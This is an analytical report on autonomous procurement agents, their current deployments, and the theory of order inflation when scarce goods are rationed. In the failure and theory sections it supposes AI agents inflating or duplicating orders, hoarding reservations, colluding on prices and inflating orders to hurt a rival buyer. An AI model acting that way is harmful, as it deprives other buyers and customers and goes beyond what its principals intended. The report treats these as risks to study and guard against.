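# Fully Automated Buyer and Seller Agents in Procurement, and What Happens in a Supply Shortage

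## Automated buying and selling, and what a shortage changes

Procurement is how an organisation finds suppliers, agrees terms, orders goods and pays for them. Companies have automated parts of it for decades, mostly paperwork such as issuing purchase orders, reordering stock when it runs low, and matching invoices to deliveries. Software now does some of the bargaining too. A buyer agent is software that buys for a company and can commit it to a deal, and a seller agent does the same for a supplier. Each works under a mandate, meaning the goals, limits and authority its company has given it. Agents already negotiate terms and close deals at scale, as PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reported in July, and companies are still working out how much authority to give them.

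A deal is fully automated when no person on either side approves it before it becomes binding. In ordinary times, a mistake in such a deal usually costs somebody a little money. Mistakes matter more in a shortage, because buyers want more at the going price than suppliers can deliver, and something has to determine who goes without. We don't yet know whether using software on both sides would make the outcome better or worse. No published account seems to describe a real shortage in which software alone made the decisions on both sides, so any answer has to rely on indirect evidence.

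### One order, from stock alert to payment

A hypothetical factory makes pumps, each with one controller chip. It uses 100 chips a week, and a new batch takes four weeks to arrive. The stock system's reorder point is the expected use during those four weeks plus a reserve against surprises, called safety stock. With a safety stock of 150, the reorder point is 4 × 100 + 150 = 550 chips. When the chips on the shelf and on order together fall to 550, the system raises an alert. A buyer agent could also forecast the weekly use itself from seasonal patterns and market news. A planner sets the parameters and reviews the exceptions, but people otherwise mostly stay out of this step.

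The alert leads to a requisition, which is an internal request to buy. A manager usually approves it, and then a request for quotes goes to several suppliers. *AI agents in procurement*, a guide by Finn and Downie from IBM, which sells such software, describes agents that compare suppliers on past performance, financial stability and reliability. A seller agent would read the request, check the available stock and reply with a price, a quantity and a delivery date. A sales manager normally has to approve a discount above a certain limit.

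Then the two sides negotiate. Each has a reservation price, the worst price it would accept, and an outside option, what it gets if the talks fail. Neither side normally reveals these. The buyer also knows how many chips it really needs, and the seller doesn't. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) bases its test of bargaining between language models on this gap in the seller's knowledge.

People keep more control over this step when more money is involved. *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, 鲍's Chinese summary of an October 2026 podcast, gives the usual progression as described by Vladimir Keil, who runs the procurement-agent start-up Lio. At first the agent only proposes a move in each round, and a person confirms it. Customers later let it negotiate alone on purchases worth thousands of dollars, then tens or hundreds of thousands. An engineer always stays involved in the largest long-term supply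 contracts. Keil sells the product, and his account covers only his own customers.

Once the two sides agree, the buyer agent can write the purchase order, check it against stock levels and past purchases, and send it. Finn and Downie describe the agent routing the order through the company's approval workflow, but they also list approval among the tasks an agent can automate. If no earlier contract covers the purchase, one forms only when the seller accepts the order, so the seller's confirmation is the step that matters most for full automation. Before confirming, the seller agent needs the supplier's available-to-promise figure, which is stock plus planned production, minus existing commitments to other customers.

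After that, the work is mostly checking. The agents track the shipment, workers at the receiving dock count the chips, software compares the order, receipt and invoice, and someone in finance releases the payment.

### Kinds of software and degrees of automation

The word "agent" covers very different kinds of programs. The reorder point is a fixed rule, so the same inputs always produce the same order and anyone can check the arithmetic. A learned pricing program instead fits its behaviour to data. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, says that German petrol stations began to adopt such programs widely in 2017, and that the programs set prices using past prices, information about competitors and the weather. A learned program works well as long as current conditions resemble the data it was fitted to.

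A language-model agent reads and writes ordinary text, so it can haggle with an unfamiliar counterpart without an agreed protocol. It is also less repeatable. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) points out that ordering agents of this kind can vary their decisions even when demand and the state of the supply chain stay the same. Real systems may well combine several kinds of program. In Xu and Zhu's design in *Parallelism or Concession* (2026), a fixed calculation sets the highest price and the number of sellers to approach, language-model agents negotiate, and a guardrail, meaning a limit enforced outside the agents, blocks any offer above that price.

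Scales for the degree of automation go back to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work, as the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts. TrustX itself adopts a newer scale of five levels from Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, who name each level after what is left for the user to do:

- an operator directs every action;
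- a collaborator plans and carries out the work together with the agent;
- a consultant gives expertise and preferences while the agent leads;
- an approver steps in only when the agent fails, meets a high risk or reaches a case that needs consent;
- an observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency stop.

A deal is fully automated when the people on both sides only observe it, so the same company can have some deals that are fully automated and others that are not. If a manager signs every order above $50,000, the company has still automated its side of smaller orders, and those deals are fully automated if the supplier has done the same. Approval can also become a formality. Feng and colleagues list meaningless approvals by disengaged users as an open design problem.

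Limits based on order value can also let orders for cheap but essential parts skip human review, a weakness that a shortage would expose. Keil gives the example of a part that arrives two weeks late and costs a large project hundreds of millions of dollars. The chip in the pump is cheap, so an order for 400 of them may fall far below the amount that triggers human review, even though the factory can't ship pumps without them.

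### When the chip runs short

If the chip runs short, as memory chips did in 2025–26, price, delivery date and quantity, which used to be close to routine, all become contested. Suppliers often don't raise the price enough to bring demand down to supply. Price controls forbid it in some markets, and a supplier may want to stay on good terms with customers it will need later. Suppliers then use an allocation rule to divide the scarce goods among their customers. The rule may favour customers who ordered first, bought most in the past, or order most now.

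Lead times also get longer, and even the simplest software can then order too much, without anyone lying or panicking. Suppose the quoted wait rises from four weeks to twelve. The reorder point becomes 12 × 100 + 150 = 1,350, so the system immediately orders about 800 extra chips, although the factory still uses 100 a week. If ten factories run the same rule, the supplier receives orders for about 8,000 extra chips. Its queue grows and it quotes a longer wait, which raises the reorder points again. When the wait falls back to four weeks, each factory has about 800 chips too many, on the shelf or on the way, and orders nothing for eight weeks.

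That swing is a form of the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more further up the supply chain. Jay Forrester of MIT described it in 1961. When a shop sells slightly more than usual, it adds a margin to its next order. The wholesaler reads the bigger order as rising demand and adds its own margin, so orders to the factory swing much more than the shop's sales did. Delays make the effect worse because firms keep ordering before their earlier orders have arrived.

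Past data also become much less useful in a shortage. Delivery records understate demand because customers received less than they wanted, while order books may overstate it if customers asked for more than they need. A forecasting program trained on data from calmer years therefore has no good measure of demand for retraining.

### Four failures

Orders can spiral even when buyers aren't gaming the system, as the reorder point shows, but a shortage also gives buyers a reason to order more than they need. If the supplier fills the same fraction of every order, a buyer that needs 100 chips and expects to receive half will ask for 200, a practice called order inflation. The buyer may also place the same order with several suppliers and plan to cancel the extras, which are called phantom orders.

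Software makes it easy for a buyer to negotiate with many sellers for the same unit. Xu and Zhu model a buyer that needs one unit by a deadline and opens *m* negotiations at once, each of which succeeds with probability *q*. The buyer gets at least one acceptance with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*, and the expected number of surplus acceptances is *mq* minus that probability. With five sellers and a 40 per cent chance at each, the buyer gets its unit about 92 per cent of the time, with slightly more than one surplus acceptance on average. If a shortage cuts the chance at each seller to 10 per cent, the buyer needs about 24 negotiations to be equally sure of getting its unit, so about 24 suppliers handle inquiries for one unit, and the average surplus rises to about 1.5 acceptances.

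Xu and Zhu's model does discourage extra negotiations, since every negotiation and every surplus acceptance costs the buyer something. But for given odds of success with each seller, a larger loss from going without justifies more negotiations, and in a shortage that loss is large. The arithmetic above also assumes that sellers are independent. Suppliers of the same chip tend to run out together, so the extra negotiations would probably add less assurance than the formula gives. Xu and Zhu test this complication separately.

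Prices can also spiral when agents react mainly to one another's prices, so that increases no longer reflect the amount of goods available. Higher prices are a normal response to scarcity because they draw out extra supply and discourage marginal purchases. But two seller agents that each set their price slightly above the other's could keep raising prices even with full warehouses. This is harder to spot during a shortage because everyone expects prices to rise.

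Goods can also go to the wrong users, depending on how we judge who should get them. In *Market-Bench* (2026), a simulated market for testing language models, the supplier gives its limited stock to the highest bids above a minimum price, and no bidder can exceed its budget. This is the right outcome if goods should go to whoever will pay the most, but a hospital supplier that needs chips for ventilators may lose to a toy maker with more cash. Other allocation rules have different problems. Allocating by order size rewards the buyer agent that inflates its order the most, and first come, first served rewards the fastest agent.

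Finally, a seller may make promises it cannot keep. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) studies a setting in which a seller agent bargains with many buyers at once in separate, sealed channels. Suppose 1,000 chips remain. The agent checks the free stock for two buyers in the same second, finds 1,000 both times, and confirms an order for 1,000 with each buyer, so the supplier has now sold 2,000. In ordinary times, next week's production covers the overlap and few people notice. Locking the stock before each confirmation would prevent this error, but it would not help a supplier whose promise depends on a delivery that its own supplier later cancels.

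### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures among AI agents by the agents' objectives. Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same clear objective but fail to align their actions. Conflict occurs between agents whose objectives differ but partly overlap. The authors define it broadly, as any outcome off the Pareto frontier, meaning that at least one agent could have done better without any other doing worse. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, as in markets that depend on competition.

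Selling the same stock twice is the clearest case of miscoordination among the four failures, if one supplier runs both conversations. Hammond and colleagues think agents are most likely to share objectives when one party deploys several of them.

Inflated orders are a form of conflict, because buyers would do better as a group if they all ordered only what they need, yet each gains by inflating its own order. Hammond and colleagues give a small-scale example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. The reorder-point loop is harder to classify because it needs no clash of aims. It fits what they call destabilising dynamics, which are feedback loops among systems that adapt to one another. This is one of seven risk factors that can lead to any of the three failures. The others are private information, network effects,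 selection pressures in training and deployment, trouble with commitment and trust, goals or abilities that emerge only in the group, and security vulnerabilities between agents.

A price spiral may be collusion if seller programs learn to keep prices up together, which can happen without any developer intending it. If buyer agents instead bid each other up, sellers gain what buyers lose, so by the definition above there is no conflict until deals that both sides wanted start to fail.

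The scheme fits worst when goods reach the wrong users. If a toy maker outbids a hospital supplier for chips, moving the chips to the hospital supplier would leave the toy maker worse off, so the outcome may well lie on the Pareto frontier. Both buyer agents may have followed their mandates perfectly. The outcome is a failure only by a standard, such as medical need, that neither mandate contains.

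### What is uncertain

Fully automated deals exist on a small scale. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let language-model agents trade their belongings for a week in December 2025, and the agents closed deals without asking for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market with a mix of stronger and weaker models. The same item sold for $2.68 more when the stronger model was the seller and $2.45 less when it was the buyer. The median price was $12, and people with the weaker model did not seem to notice the difference. In a shortage, a gap like that might decide who gets parts at all, but Anthropic did not test scarcity. The closest example in its account is a lab-grown ruby, which several interested parties bid up from $60 to $65.

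There is less evidence from industrial procurement. Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that systems of several advanced agents were still rare, or confined to controlled settings such as automated warehouses. Deployment has grown since, but companies have little reason to publish their agents' mandates or negotiation logs, and researchers cannot create a real shortage for an experiment. The substitutes are imperfect because mathematical models fix the buyers' motives in advance, laboratory games put no factory at risk, and people made most of the decisions in past shortages.

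Even the direction of the effect is unsettled. In simulated supply chains, *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found that language-model agents reproduce the bullwhip effect, but with much lower order variance than human players in earlier studies. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* instead examines the agent bullwhip, which is the variation between repeated runs of the same ordering agents. This variation increases further up the chain and over time. Both findings can be true, but a company goes through a given shortage only once, so a low average variance would not protect it from a bad run.

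## Procurement agents now in use

In most documented cases where software negotiates for a buyer, a person still negotiates for the supplier, and the purchases are small or routine. Most published results come from firms that sell the software or from satisfied customers who agreed to talk to researchers.

### Walmart and Maersk

The best-known buyer agent comes from Pactum, a start-up founded in 2019. According to Fortune (2021), its co-founder Martin Rand wanted to take the human out of at least one side of a negotiation. *Procurement in the Age of Automation* (Lacity and van Hoek, 2023), an MIT Sloan Management Review study of dozens of organisations, describes how companies such as Walmart and Maersk set up a negotiating chatbot. Buyers first choose the suppliers and define the trade-offs they would accept, such as a discount in exchange for earlier payment. The chatbot then presents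 alternatives to a person at the supplier, without the buyers taking part.

Walmart first used its chatbot to renegotiate contracts with tail-end suppliers, the many small firms that together receive a small part of its spending. It later extended the chatbot to mid-tier suppliers and to more countries. Walmart saved 7 to 10 per cent on average, and the suppliers got earlier payment, better termination conditions or a chance to sell more. Some of these deals, such as those on replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items, need no approval on Walmart's side, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025). Walmart was still using the Pactum chatbot in July 2026 to discuss payment terms and price discounts with suppliers (Procurement Magazine, 2026).

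Maersk, the shipping company, uses its chatbot mainly for inland transport, where there is too little traffic to justify an auction. The company selects a trucking company for each region in advance, and the chatbot leads the negotiation when Maersk needs a truck. A human expert approves the final agreement, so the chatbot has less authority than Walmart's. Revilla and Saenz found that it got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier.

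The chatbots' savings are hard to establish. Lacity and van Hoek report that Maersk saved 7 to 8 per cent on $1 billion of annual spending, and that Walmart International gained at least 5 per cent on more than $7 billion. But both figures seem to include e-auctions, in which people at competing suppliers enter lower and lower bids within a time limit. Pactum's own figures vary a lot. Its *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous* puts typical cost reductions at 1 to 7 per cent, while its case study *a top 5 global logistics company achieves 29% lower trucking route rates* claims a far larger saving for an unnamed customer. The case study compares the new rates with the customer's existing ones, so a general fall in trucking prices would also count as a saving.

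Walmart's saving of 7 to 10 per cent also depends on the baseline. Large companies usually offer tail-end suppliers a standard deal without negotiating, so the saving shows that some negotiation is better than none, but it is little evidence of whether software bargains better than a person would. Walmart's buyers can also opt out of automation if they document their reasons, so the automated deals are probably the ones that suited it best. Some vendors have a further reason to count savings generously, because their customers pay them out of the savings. Genuine Cable Group, a US company that was preparing its own chatbot in 2023, has this arrangement with its software provider.

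Lacity and van Hoek argue that these tools rule out surprises because their results are deterministic. The same settings and supplier replies lead to the same offer, which is reassuring for a single deal but less so for a whole market. The pump factory's reorder-point rule is also deterministic, and ten factories running it still flooded their supplier with orders.

### Do suppliers have agents too?

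The boldest claim that both buyers and sellers are becoming automated comes from Keelvar, which sells software for running sourcing events, where a buyer invites several suppliers to bid. In *The Two-Sided Agentic Market*, its chief executive, Holland, writes that agents now operate 90 per cent of the events on Keelvar's platform. These agents take in the request, invite suppliers, collect bids, give feedback between rounds and recommend a winner. Half of all events finish within about two hours.

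Suppliers' own bidding agents began to take part in December 2025. Holland counts 74 such "machine-to-machine" events that month and 1,420 in July 2026, or about 8 per cent of all events on the platform. He predicts that they will exceed 50 per cent by the end of 2027. If his counts are right, the number of events has grown, but the growth is recent and uneven. The three months to July averaged 668 events a month, with about 70 per cent of the total in July alone. Holland warns that the monthly figures fluctuate as individual suppliers switch on new categories.

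An event counts as machine-to-machine if at least one supplier responds through a bidding agent, even if all the other bidders are people and one of them wins. The buyer's agent finishes by making a recommendation, and Holland advises companies to require human approval for awards above a spending threshold. Some of the 1,420 events may well have ended in fully automated deals, but he doesn't say how many, and he gives no prices or savings for them.

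The suppliers' agents are fairly simple. A supplier encodes its pricing logic once, for example as a rate card with surcharges and volume discounts, and the software applies it to each request and to the feedback that follows. This works best where requests are frequent, urgent and easy to price by formula. Holland lists freight, parcels, packaging reorders, maintenance supplies and services with standard rates as examples. The agent can respond at any hour, including on public holidays. How well it handles a shortage depends on whether somebody has encoded what to do when stock runs low.

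No independent source seems to have checked Keelvar's numbers. Sellers use agents too, though the evidence comes mostly from freight. At the freight broker C.H. Robinson, an account team sets a pricing strategy, a customer emails a request, and an agent creates the quote (C.H. Robinson, 2026). FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson leveraging AI tools to answer email requests for quotes* describes an earlier version, in which a language model handled the emails and a separate pricing engine supplied the price. C.H. Robinson has since reported more than a million quotes, at 32 seconds each. The customer still has to accept a quote before it becomes a deal.

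Trucking companies have similar tools, but with less authority. Numeo's *Can AI Negotiate Freight Rates?* describes software that drafts counter-offers at a target rate and never books below a floor. The dispatcher sets the target and clicks "accept". On the buying side, project44 (2026) introduced a freight agent in February that selects carriers and negotiates, and the company also says teams stay in control. Freight therefore already has software that can negotiate for buyers and for sellers, and a company could connect the two by removing the last approvals. But this evidence again comes from sellers of the technology, and it doesn't show how often anyone has removed those approvals.

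Other recent accounts still treat bargaining between two companies' agents as a future development. According to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Could Make Net 30 Obsolete* (2026), buyer and supplier agents "may eventually" negotiate payment dates and discounts with each other. Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) presents a demonstration in which a consumer's agent bargains with a hotel's agent, but the consumer must still give approval before any payment. The best-documented market with software on both sides is still the one in which Anthropic's employees traded their belongings, which was not procurement.

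### How many companies use them

In January and February 2026, the research firm Foundry surveyed 240 senior procurement leaders in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific region for Zycus, a procurement software company. *Most Procurement AI Investments Are Stalling* (Jain, 2026) reports that 82 per cent were open to AI agents "negotiating purchases on their behalf" and 6 per cent already had agents doing it. All respondents worked at companies with at least $500 million in revenue, or $750 million in North America, so the survey does not cover small firms.

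Six per cent of 240 is about 14 people. If the sample were random, the 90 per cent confidence interval would be roughly 3.5 to 8.5 per cent. The phrase "on their behalf" could include cases where a person approves each deal, so the share whose buying side is fully automated is probably lower. Jain, who works in marketing at Zycus, calls the survey's separate figure for end-to-end autonomy an "aspirational upper bound" and says the companies' answers about governance don't support it.

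Keelvar's 90 per cent and Foundry's 6 per cent can both be right. Keelvar counts events on a platform that companies buy to automate sourcing, and a company with thousands of small automated events can still negotiate most of its spending by hand. Foundry counts people at large companies, whichever software they use. Neither figure measures the share of spending that agents commit, which would matter more in a shortage.

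Other surveys also show a lot of interest but little full autonomy. In 2026, BCG asked more than 200 technology and procurement specialists about buying technology, such as software licences and cloud services. A clear majority of companies kept a human in control, and 71 per cent of respondents named trust in autonomous decisions as a barrier. Outside procurement, Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers of business software and found that 75 per cent were at least piloting some kind of AI agent, but only 15 per cent were considering fully autonomous ones. Gartner (2026) surveyed 101 chief procurement officers early that year and found that only 36 per cent were very confident that they could redesign roles and processes around AI.

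### Why small purchases come first

Companies use agents for smaller purchases mainly because buyers rarely negotiated them before. Typically, about 20 per cent of a company's suppliers receive 80 per cent of its spending, so buyers spend their time on those. According to 鲍's summary, Vladimir Keil of Lio says that large companies hardly negotiate purchases below $50,000. Holland likewise writes that most agent-run events on his platform did not replace work that people did before.

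Small purchases also tend to repeat, which spreads the cost of setting up an agent over many deals, and they often have standard specifications and prices. Mistakes on these purchases cost little, and Keil argues that even a mediocre negotiating agent carries almost no risk, because the alternative was not to negotiate at all.

Keil's argument is persuasive when goods are plentiful but much weaker in a shortage. Buyers used to pay the asking price and receive the goods. If an agent instead haggles over 3 per cent on a cheap chip that the pump factory can't do without, the supplier can sell to another customer who is waiting.

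Keeping scarce and critical parts away from agents would help, but companies choose which purchases to leave to people by the size of the contract and the importance of the relationship. Keelvar's platform still hosts about 1,700 human-run events a month, which Holland describes as the strategic ones, and Lio keeps an engineer involved in its customers' largest supply contracts. None of the companies here describes a rule for taking a part away from an agent when supply gets tight.

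Some procurement agents already automate purchases of parts and raw materials. Walker's Shortbread, a Scottish baked-goods manufacturer, used automated negotiations, mainly e-auctions, for 90 per cent of its spending on raw ingredients in the first half of 2023. Pactum now sells an agent for direct materials, the goods that go into a company's own products. The agent monitors price changes across thousands of items, looks for opportunities to negotiate and can close deals itself.

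The Japanese technology company NEC comes closest to automating the decisions that matter in a shortage, with an agent that negotiates delivery dates and quantities. NEC tested it at one of its group companies in November 2024, on about 1,300 parts (NEC, 2025). The agent reached 95 per cent of the agreements without help from procurement staff, and an adjustment that used to take hours or days took about 80 seconds. These are NEC's own figures, and they measure whether the two sides agreed, not whether the parts arrived. Staff still had to handle the other 5 per cent, or about 65 parts if each part needed one agreement. In a shortage, many more suppliers would presumably refuse the dates and quantities the agent proposes, and staff used to 65 exceptions might suddenly face several hundred.

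### Shocks, shortages and failures

The closest documented case of these systems under pressure is Maersk's use of Pactum in about 2022. In FreightWaves' *Pactum using AI to revolutionize shipping contract negotiations*, Rand says that Maersk came to Pactum because high inflation and unstable energy prices had made annual contracts hard to sustain. Instead, Pactum's agent contacted local truckers a couple of weeks before a ship reached port and agreed on routes at current market prices. The truckers got a guaranteed volume, and Maersk avoided a last-minute search for trucks when the ship arrived. Some large trucking companies then asked Pactum for their own bot.

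This suggests that agents can help when prices move quickly, because they can renegotiate far more often than people can. But Rand was describing his own product, and he gave no figures for prices paid or loads left behind. A shortage also involves more than volatile prices. If there had been too few trucks, Maersk's agent would have had to compete for them with other companies' buyers, and Rand didn't explain how it would have done that.

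Other evidence comes from conditions that favoured buyers. ASCM, an association for supply-chain professionals, described Walmart as using the chatbot when a slowing economy and excess inventory had given retailers back the bargaining power they lost during earlier spikes in demand. E-auctions depend even more on plentiful supply, because they work by making suppliers compete. Maersk accepted from the start that a buyer might skip an e-auction if there were too few bidders.

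Maersk has a slower process for such cases. A supplier fills in a blank price sheet, and the software marks each price green, amber or red according to how competitive it is. The event stays open for a few days so that the supplier can seek discounts from its own suppliers. Maersk uses this process even when there is only one viable supplier, so the process could keep running in a shortage, but a red mark puts little pressure on a supplier that knows the buyer has no alternative. Lacity and van Hoek give no separate results for this process.

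Evidence from the recent tariff changes is thinner. Pactum's chief executive told CPOstrategy (2025) that its software is highly effective at renegotiating contracts when companies have to rebuild their supplier networks, but Pactum has an interest in selling that software. Keelvar's *Procurement Teams Using AI Are 3x More Resilient to Market Shocks* (2026) is based on a survey of procurement professionals. The survey can show that companies with more AI report coping better, but those companies may also have more money, better data or more suppliers to choose from. Revilla and Saenz describe a more modest use at IDEXX Laboratories, which used AI to find out which of its more than 70 suppliers were vulnerable to sanctions on Russia, so that it could adjust their contracts early. This kind of analysis doesn't require an agent with authority to buy anything.

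No public report seems to describe a serious failure by any of these systems, or how one performed when a supplier had to ration its goods. This is weak evidence that they are safe. A company whose agent lost an allocation or ordered a year's supply by mistake would have little reason to announce it, and outsiders might see only a late product or a large write-off. The results companies publish would not reveal the problem either, since an agent can save 5 per cent on price and close every deal in 80 seconds while the factory waits for parts. To judge an agent in a shortage, we would need to know how much of each order arrived, how late it was and how many orders the buyer later cancelled.

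## Theory: why rationing rewards inflated orders

Researchers in operations management have worked out how strongly rationing encourages buyers to inflate orders and which allocation rules remove the incentive. Their models show which orders would be profitable under given rules and costs. Experiments are needed to test whether a particular person or program would place those orders.

The central paper, *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997), examines the causes of the bullwhip effect, in which buyers' orders vary more than their sales. Forrester had traced the effect to firms' ordering policies, and John Sterman had traced it to misjudgements by human players in an ordering game. Lee and colleagues modelled buyers who make no mistakes and minimise their own expected costs, and found that the effect still occurs, so careful software alone may not cure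 it. They concluded that firms should work on the rules, contracts and information in the supply chain rather than on the people placing orders. By the same reasoning, a more capable buyer agent may simply be better at inflating its orders.

### The rationing game

In the paper's rationing game, several identical retailers order from one manufacturer before anyone knows how much it will produce. If the orders exceed the output, the manufacturer uses proportional allocation, filling the same fraction of every order. A retailer loses money on each unit it is short and on each unit left over. With unlimited supply, it would weigh these two costs against its uncertain sales. For example, if a missing unit costs nine times as much as a leftover one, the retailer orders enough to cover demand 90 per cent of the time.

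Lee and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of orders in which no retailer could gain by changing only its own. They prove that in a symmetric equilibrium each retailer orders at least as much as it would with unlimited supply, and normally more.

In a simplified version, the risk of surplus limits how much buyers order. Suppose three buyers need exactly 50 units each, and a surplus unit costs a buyer 1 while a missing unit costs 3. With probability *s* the supplier has only 120 units, and otherwise it can fill every order. If all three order *z*, ordering one more unit brings a buyer about 26.7/*z* extra units in a shortage, which saves it 80/*z*. If supply is ample, the extra unit is surplus and costs 1. The expected saving and expected cost balance when *z* = 80*s*/(1 − *s*). Each buyer therefore orders 80 units when the chance of a shortage is 50 per cent, 240 when it is 75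 per cent, and 720 when it is 90 per cent.

If the shortage happens, each buyer receives 40 units in all three cases, so inflating their orders gains them nothing. If it doesn't happen, a buyer that ordered 720 has 670 units too many. Only the risk of being stuck with that surplus limits the orders, and this risk falls as the shortage becomes more certain or as surplus goods become easier to return. Lee and colleagues accordingly list free returns and generous cancellation terms among the causes of gaming.

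The game also explains why the manufacturer sees a larger upswing than the shops do. Retailers order roughly what they need in slack periods and much more than they need when demand rises. The effect can also spread through the chain, with wholesalers inflating their orders to the manufacturer and retailers inflating theirs when they expect their wholesaler to run short.

### How the orders spiral

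Now suppose everyone knows there are only 120 units, surplus orders cost nothing, and buyers can revise their orders as often as they like. The price is fixed, and the three buyers still need 50 units each. If each orders what it needs, the orders total 150 and each buyer receives 40.

One buyer can get more by raising its order. If the other two order 100 between them, it can receive 50 by ordering *z* units, where *z* × 120/(*z* + 100) = 50, so *z* is about 71. The others then receive only 35 each. They can make the same calculation, and if all three base each new order on the others' last orders, everyone orders 71, then 102, then 146. After ten rounds each orders about 1,770. Each still receives 40, but the supplier has orders for more than 5,300 units when the buyers need 150.

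The same calculation works for any number of buyers. Let *n* buyers each need *d*, let the supplier have *K* units with *K* > *d*, and let every buyer's last order be *z*. A buyer that wants to receive *d* must place a new order *y* such that

*yK* / (*y* + (*n* − 1)*z*) = *d*, which gives *y* = *z* × (*n* − 1)*d* / (*K* − *d*).

Orders therefore multiply by (*n* − 1)*d*/(*K* − *d*) each round, which in the example is 100/70, or about 1.43. The factor exceeds 1 when (*n* − 1)*d* > *K* − *d*, which simplifies to *nd* > *K*, so orders keep growing exactly when total need exceeds supply. They grow faster when the shortage is larger. With 149 units, orders grow by about 1 per cent a round and take 69 rounds to double. With 100 units, they double every round.

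This version assumes that buyers know one another's orders, but orders can spiral even if they don't. A buyer that received 80 per cent of its last order could divide its need by 0.8 to set its next one. If all three buyers adjust this way each round, orders grow by a factor of *nd*/*K*, or 1.25 a round, which again exceeds 1 exactly when there is a shortage. After ten rounds each buyer orders about 466. A few lines of code could implement this rule, so even simple agents could produce the spiral.

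Looking further ahead would not help the agents either. For any finite orders the three place, each buyer either receives less than it needs or could be pushed below its need by the others, and a buyer that is short gains by ordering more. The game therefore has no equilibrium, and a buyer can justify almost any order by expecting the others to place large ones. The danger comes when supply recovers. If the supplier had 600 units while each order stood at 1,770, proportional allocation would send each buyer 200 units, four times its need. A buyer that could still cancel would leave the supplier with the surplus instead.

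### Three allocation rules

Besides proportional allocation, a supplier can divide scarce goods by linear or uniform allocation. Linear allocation subtracts the same number of units from every order, stopping at zero. Uniform allocation fills every order smaller than an equal share and divides the remaining units equally among the larger orders. The three rules give the same result when all orders are equal, so suppose the buyers need 30, 50 and 70 units and the supplier again has 120.

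| Rule | Units received if all order honestly | Units received if the largest buyer orders 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 24, 40, 56 | 22, 36, 62 |
| Linear | 20, 40, 60 | 15, 35, 70 |
| Uniform | 30, 45, 45 | 30, 45, 45 |

A buyer can get more units by inflating its order under both proportional and linear allocation, but orders grow more slowly under the linear rule. In the earlier example with three equal buyers, a buyer under the linear rule must order 15 units more than each of the others to receive its full 50. Orders therefore rise by 15 a round and reach 200 after ten rounds, compared with 1,770 under the proportional rule.

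Uniform allocation removes the incentive to inflate orders. The largest buyer receives 45 whether it orders 70 or 7,000, and the smallest already receives everything it needs. Neither could gain by ordering less. As Liu (2012) explains in *Equilibrium Analysis of Capacity Allocation with Demand Competition*, honest ordering is then an equilibrium at any supplier capacity, provided the buyers serve separate markets. Under rules that always give a larger order a larger allocation, there may be no equilibrium.

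A ceiling on orders can restore an equilibrium. *Supply Chain Networks* (2026) analyses a network in which no firm can order more than its own capacity, and proves that a unique equilibrium exists. Inflating orders in this network never reduces the total delivered, but it changes who receives the goods. In the example with unequal needs, if no buyer may order more than 120 units under the proportional rule, the equilibrium orders are 80, 120 and 120, and the buyers receive 30, 45 and 45. This is the same division as under uniform allocation, because the two larger buyers both order the maximum. Compared with honest orders, the smallest buyer gains 6 units and the largest loses 11.

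### Buyers that compete for the same customers

Uniform allocation works because a buyer has no use for more goods than it needs. That changes when two buyers sell to the same customers, because neither can sell the units its rival holds. Liu studies two retailers who sell everything they receive and whose prices fall as their combined sales rise.

Suppose the stronger retailer's profit per unit is 130 minus the total number of units the two sell, and the weaker retailer's is 110 minus the same total. With unlimited supply, the stronger one would order 50 and the weaker one 30. A supplier with 84 units could fill both orders and have 4 left. But if the weaker retailer orders 42, total orders reach 92, rationing begins, and uniform allocation gives each retailer 42. The weaker retailer gains 12 units, 8 of them from its rival, so the total on the market rises by only 4. The weaker retailer's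 profit rises from 900 to 1,092, and its rival's falls from 2,500 to 1,932.

So an inflated order can create rationing where there was no shortage. In this example, inflating an order raises a retailer's profit as long as the supplier has fewer than 90 units. Above that, both retailers order honestly and buy only 80 in total, so the supplier sells more with a capacity of 84 than with a capacity of 95. Liu proves that both oddities can occur in general within the model, which assumes that prices fall in a straight line as sales rise. *A Certain Notion of Strategy Freedom under Retail Competition in Claims Problems* (2024) drops that assumption and examines when the orders that buyers would place with unlimited supply remain an equilibrium under rationing.

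The price final customers pay depends on how severe the shortage is. In *Mechanism Design for Capacity Allocation under Price Competition*, Furuhata, Perrussel and Zhang study retailers who receive their allocations and then compete on price. If supply is below what a single monopolist would choose to sell, the retail price depends only on total supply, so the allocation rule affects how revenue is divided among retailers but not what customers pay. In a milder shortage, a very uneven allocation can raise the price, because the retailer with the most stock may earn more by selling only part of it.

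This weakens the case for uniform allocation in industrial markets. Two pump makers that buy the same chip may well compete for the same orders, and a buyer agent instructed to maximise profit could find this tactic even if nobody told it to hurt the rival.

### Truthful orders can cost the buyers money

An allocation rule is truth-inducing if it leads buyers to order exactly what they need. *Capacity Choice and Allocation* (Cachon and Lariviere, 1999) proves that no such rule maximises the retailers' total profit, even when they sell in separate markets.

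The buyers who need 30, 50 and 70 units show why. Suppose each buyer's loss equals the square of its shortfall, so that each missing unit adds more to the loss than the one before. The total loss is then smallest when all three buyers are short by the same amount. With honest orders, linear allocation leaves each buyer 10 units short, for a total loss of 300. The total is 332 under proportional allocation and 650 under uniform allocation, where the shortfalls are 0, 5 and 25. To reduce the loss under uniform allocation, the supplier has to give more to buyers who report a greater need, which rewards buyers for overstating their need.

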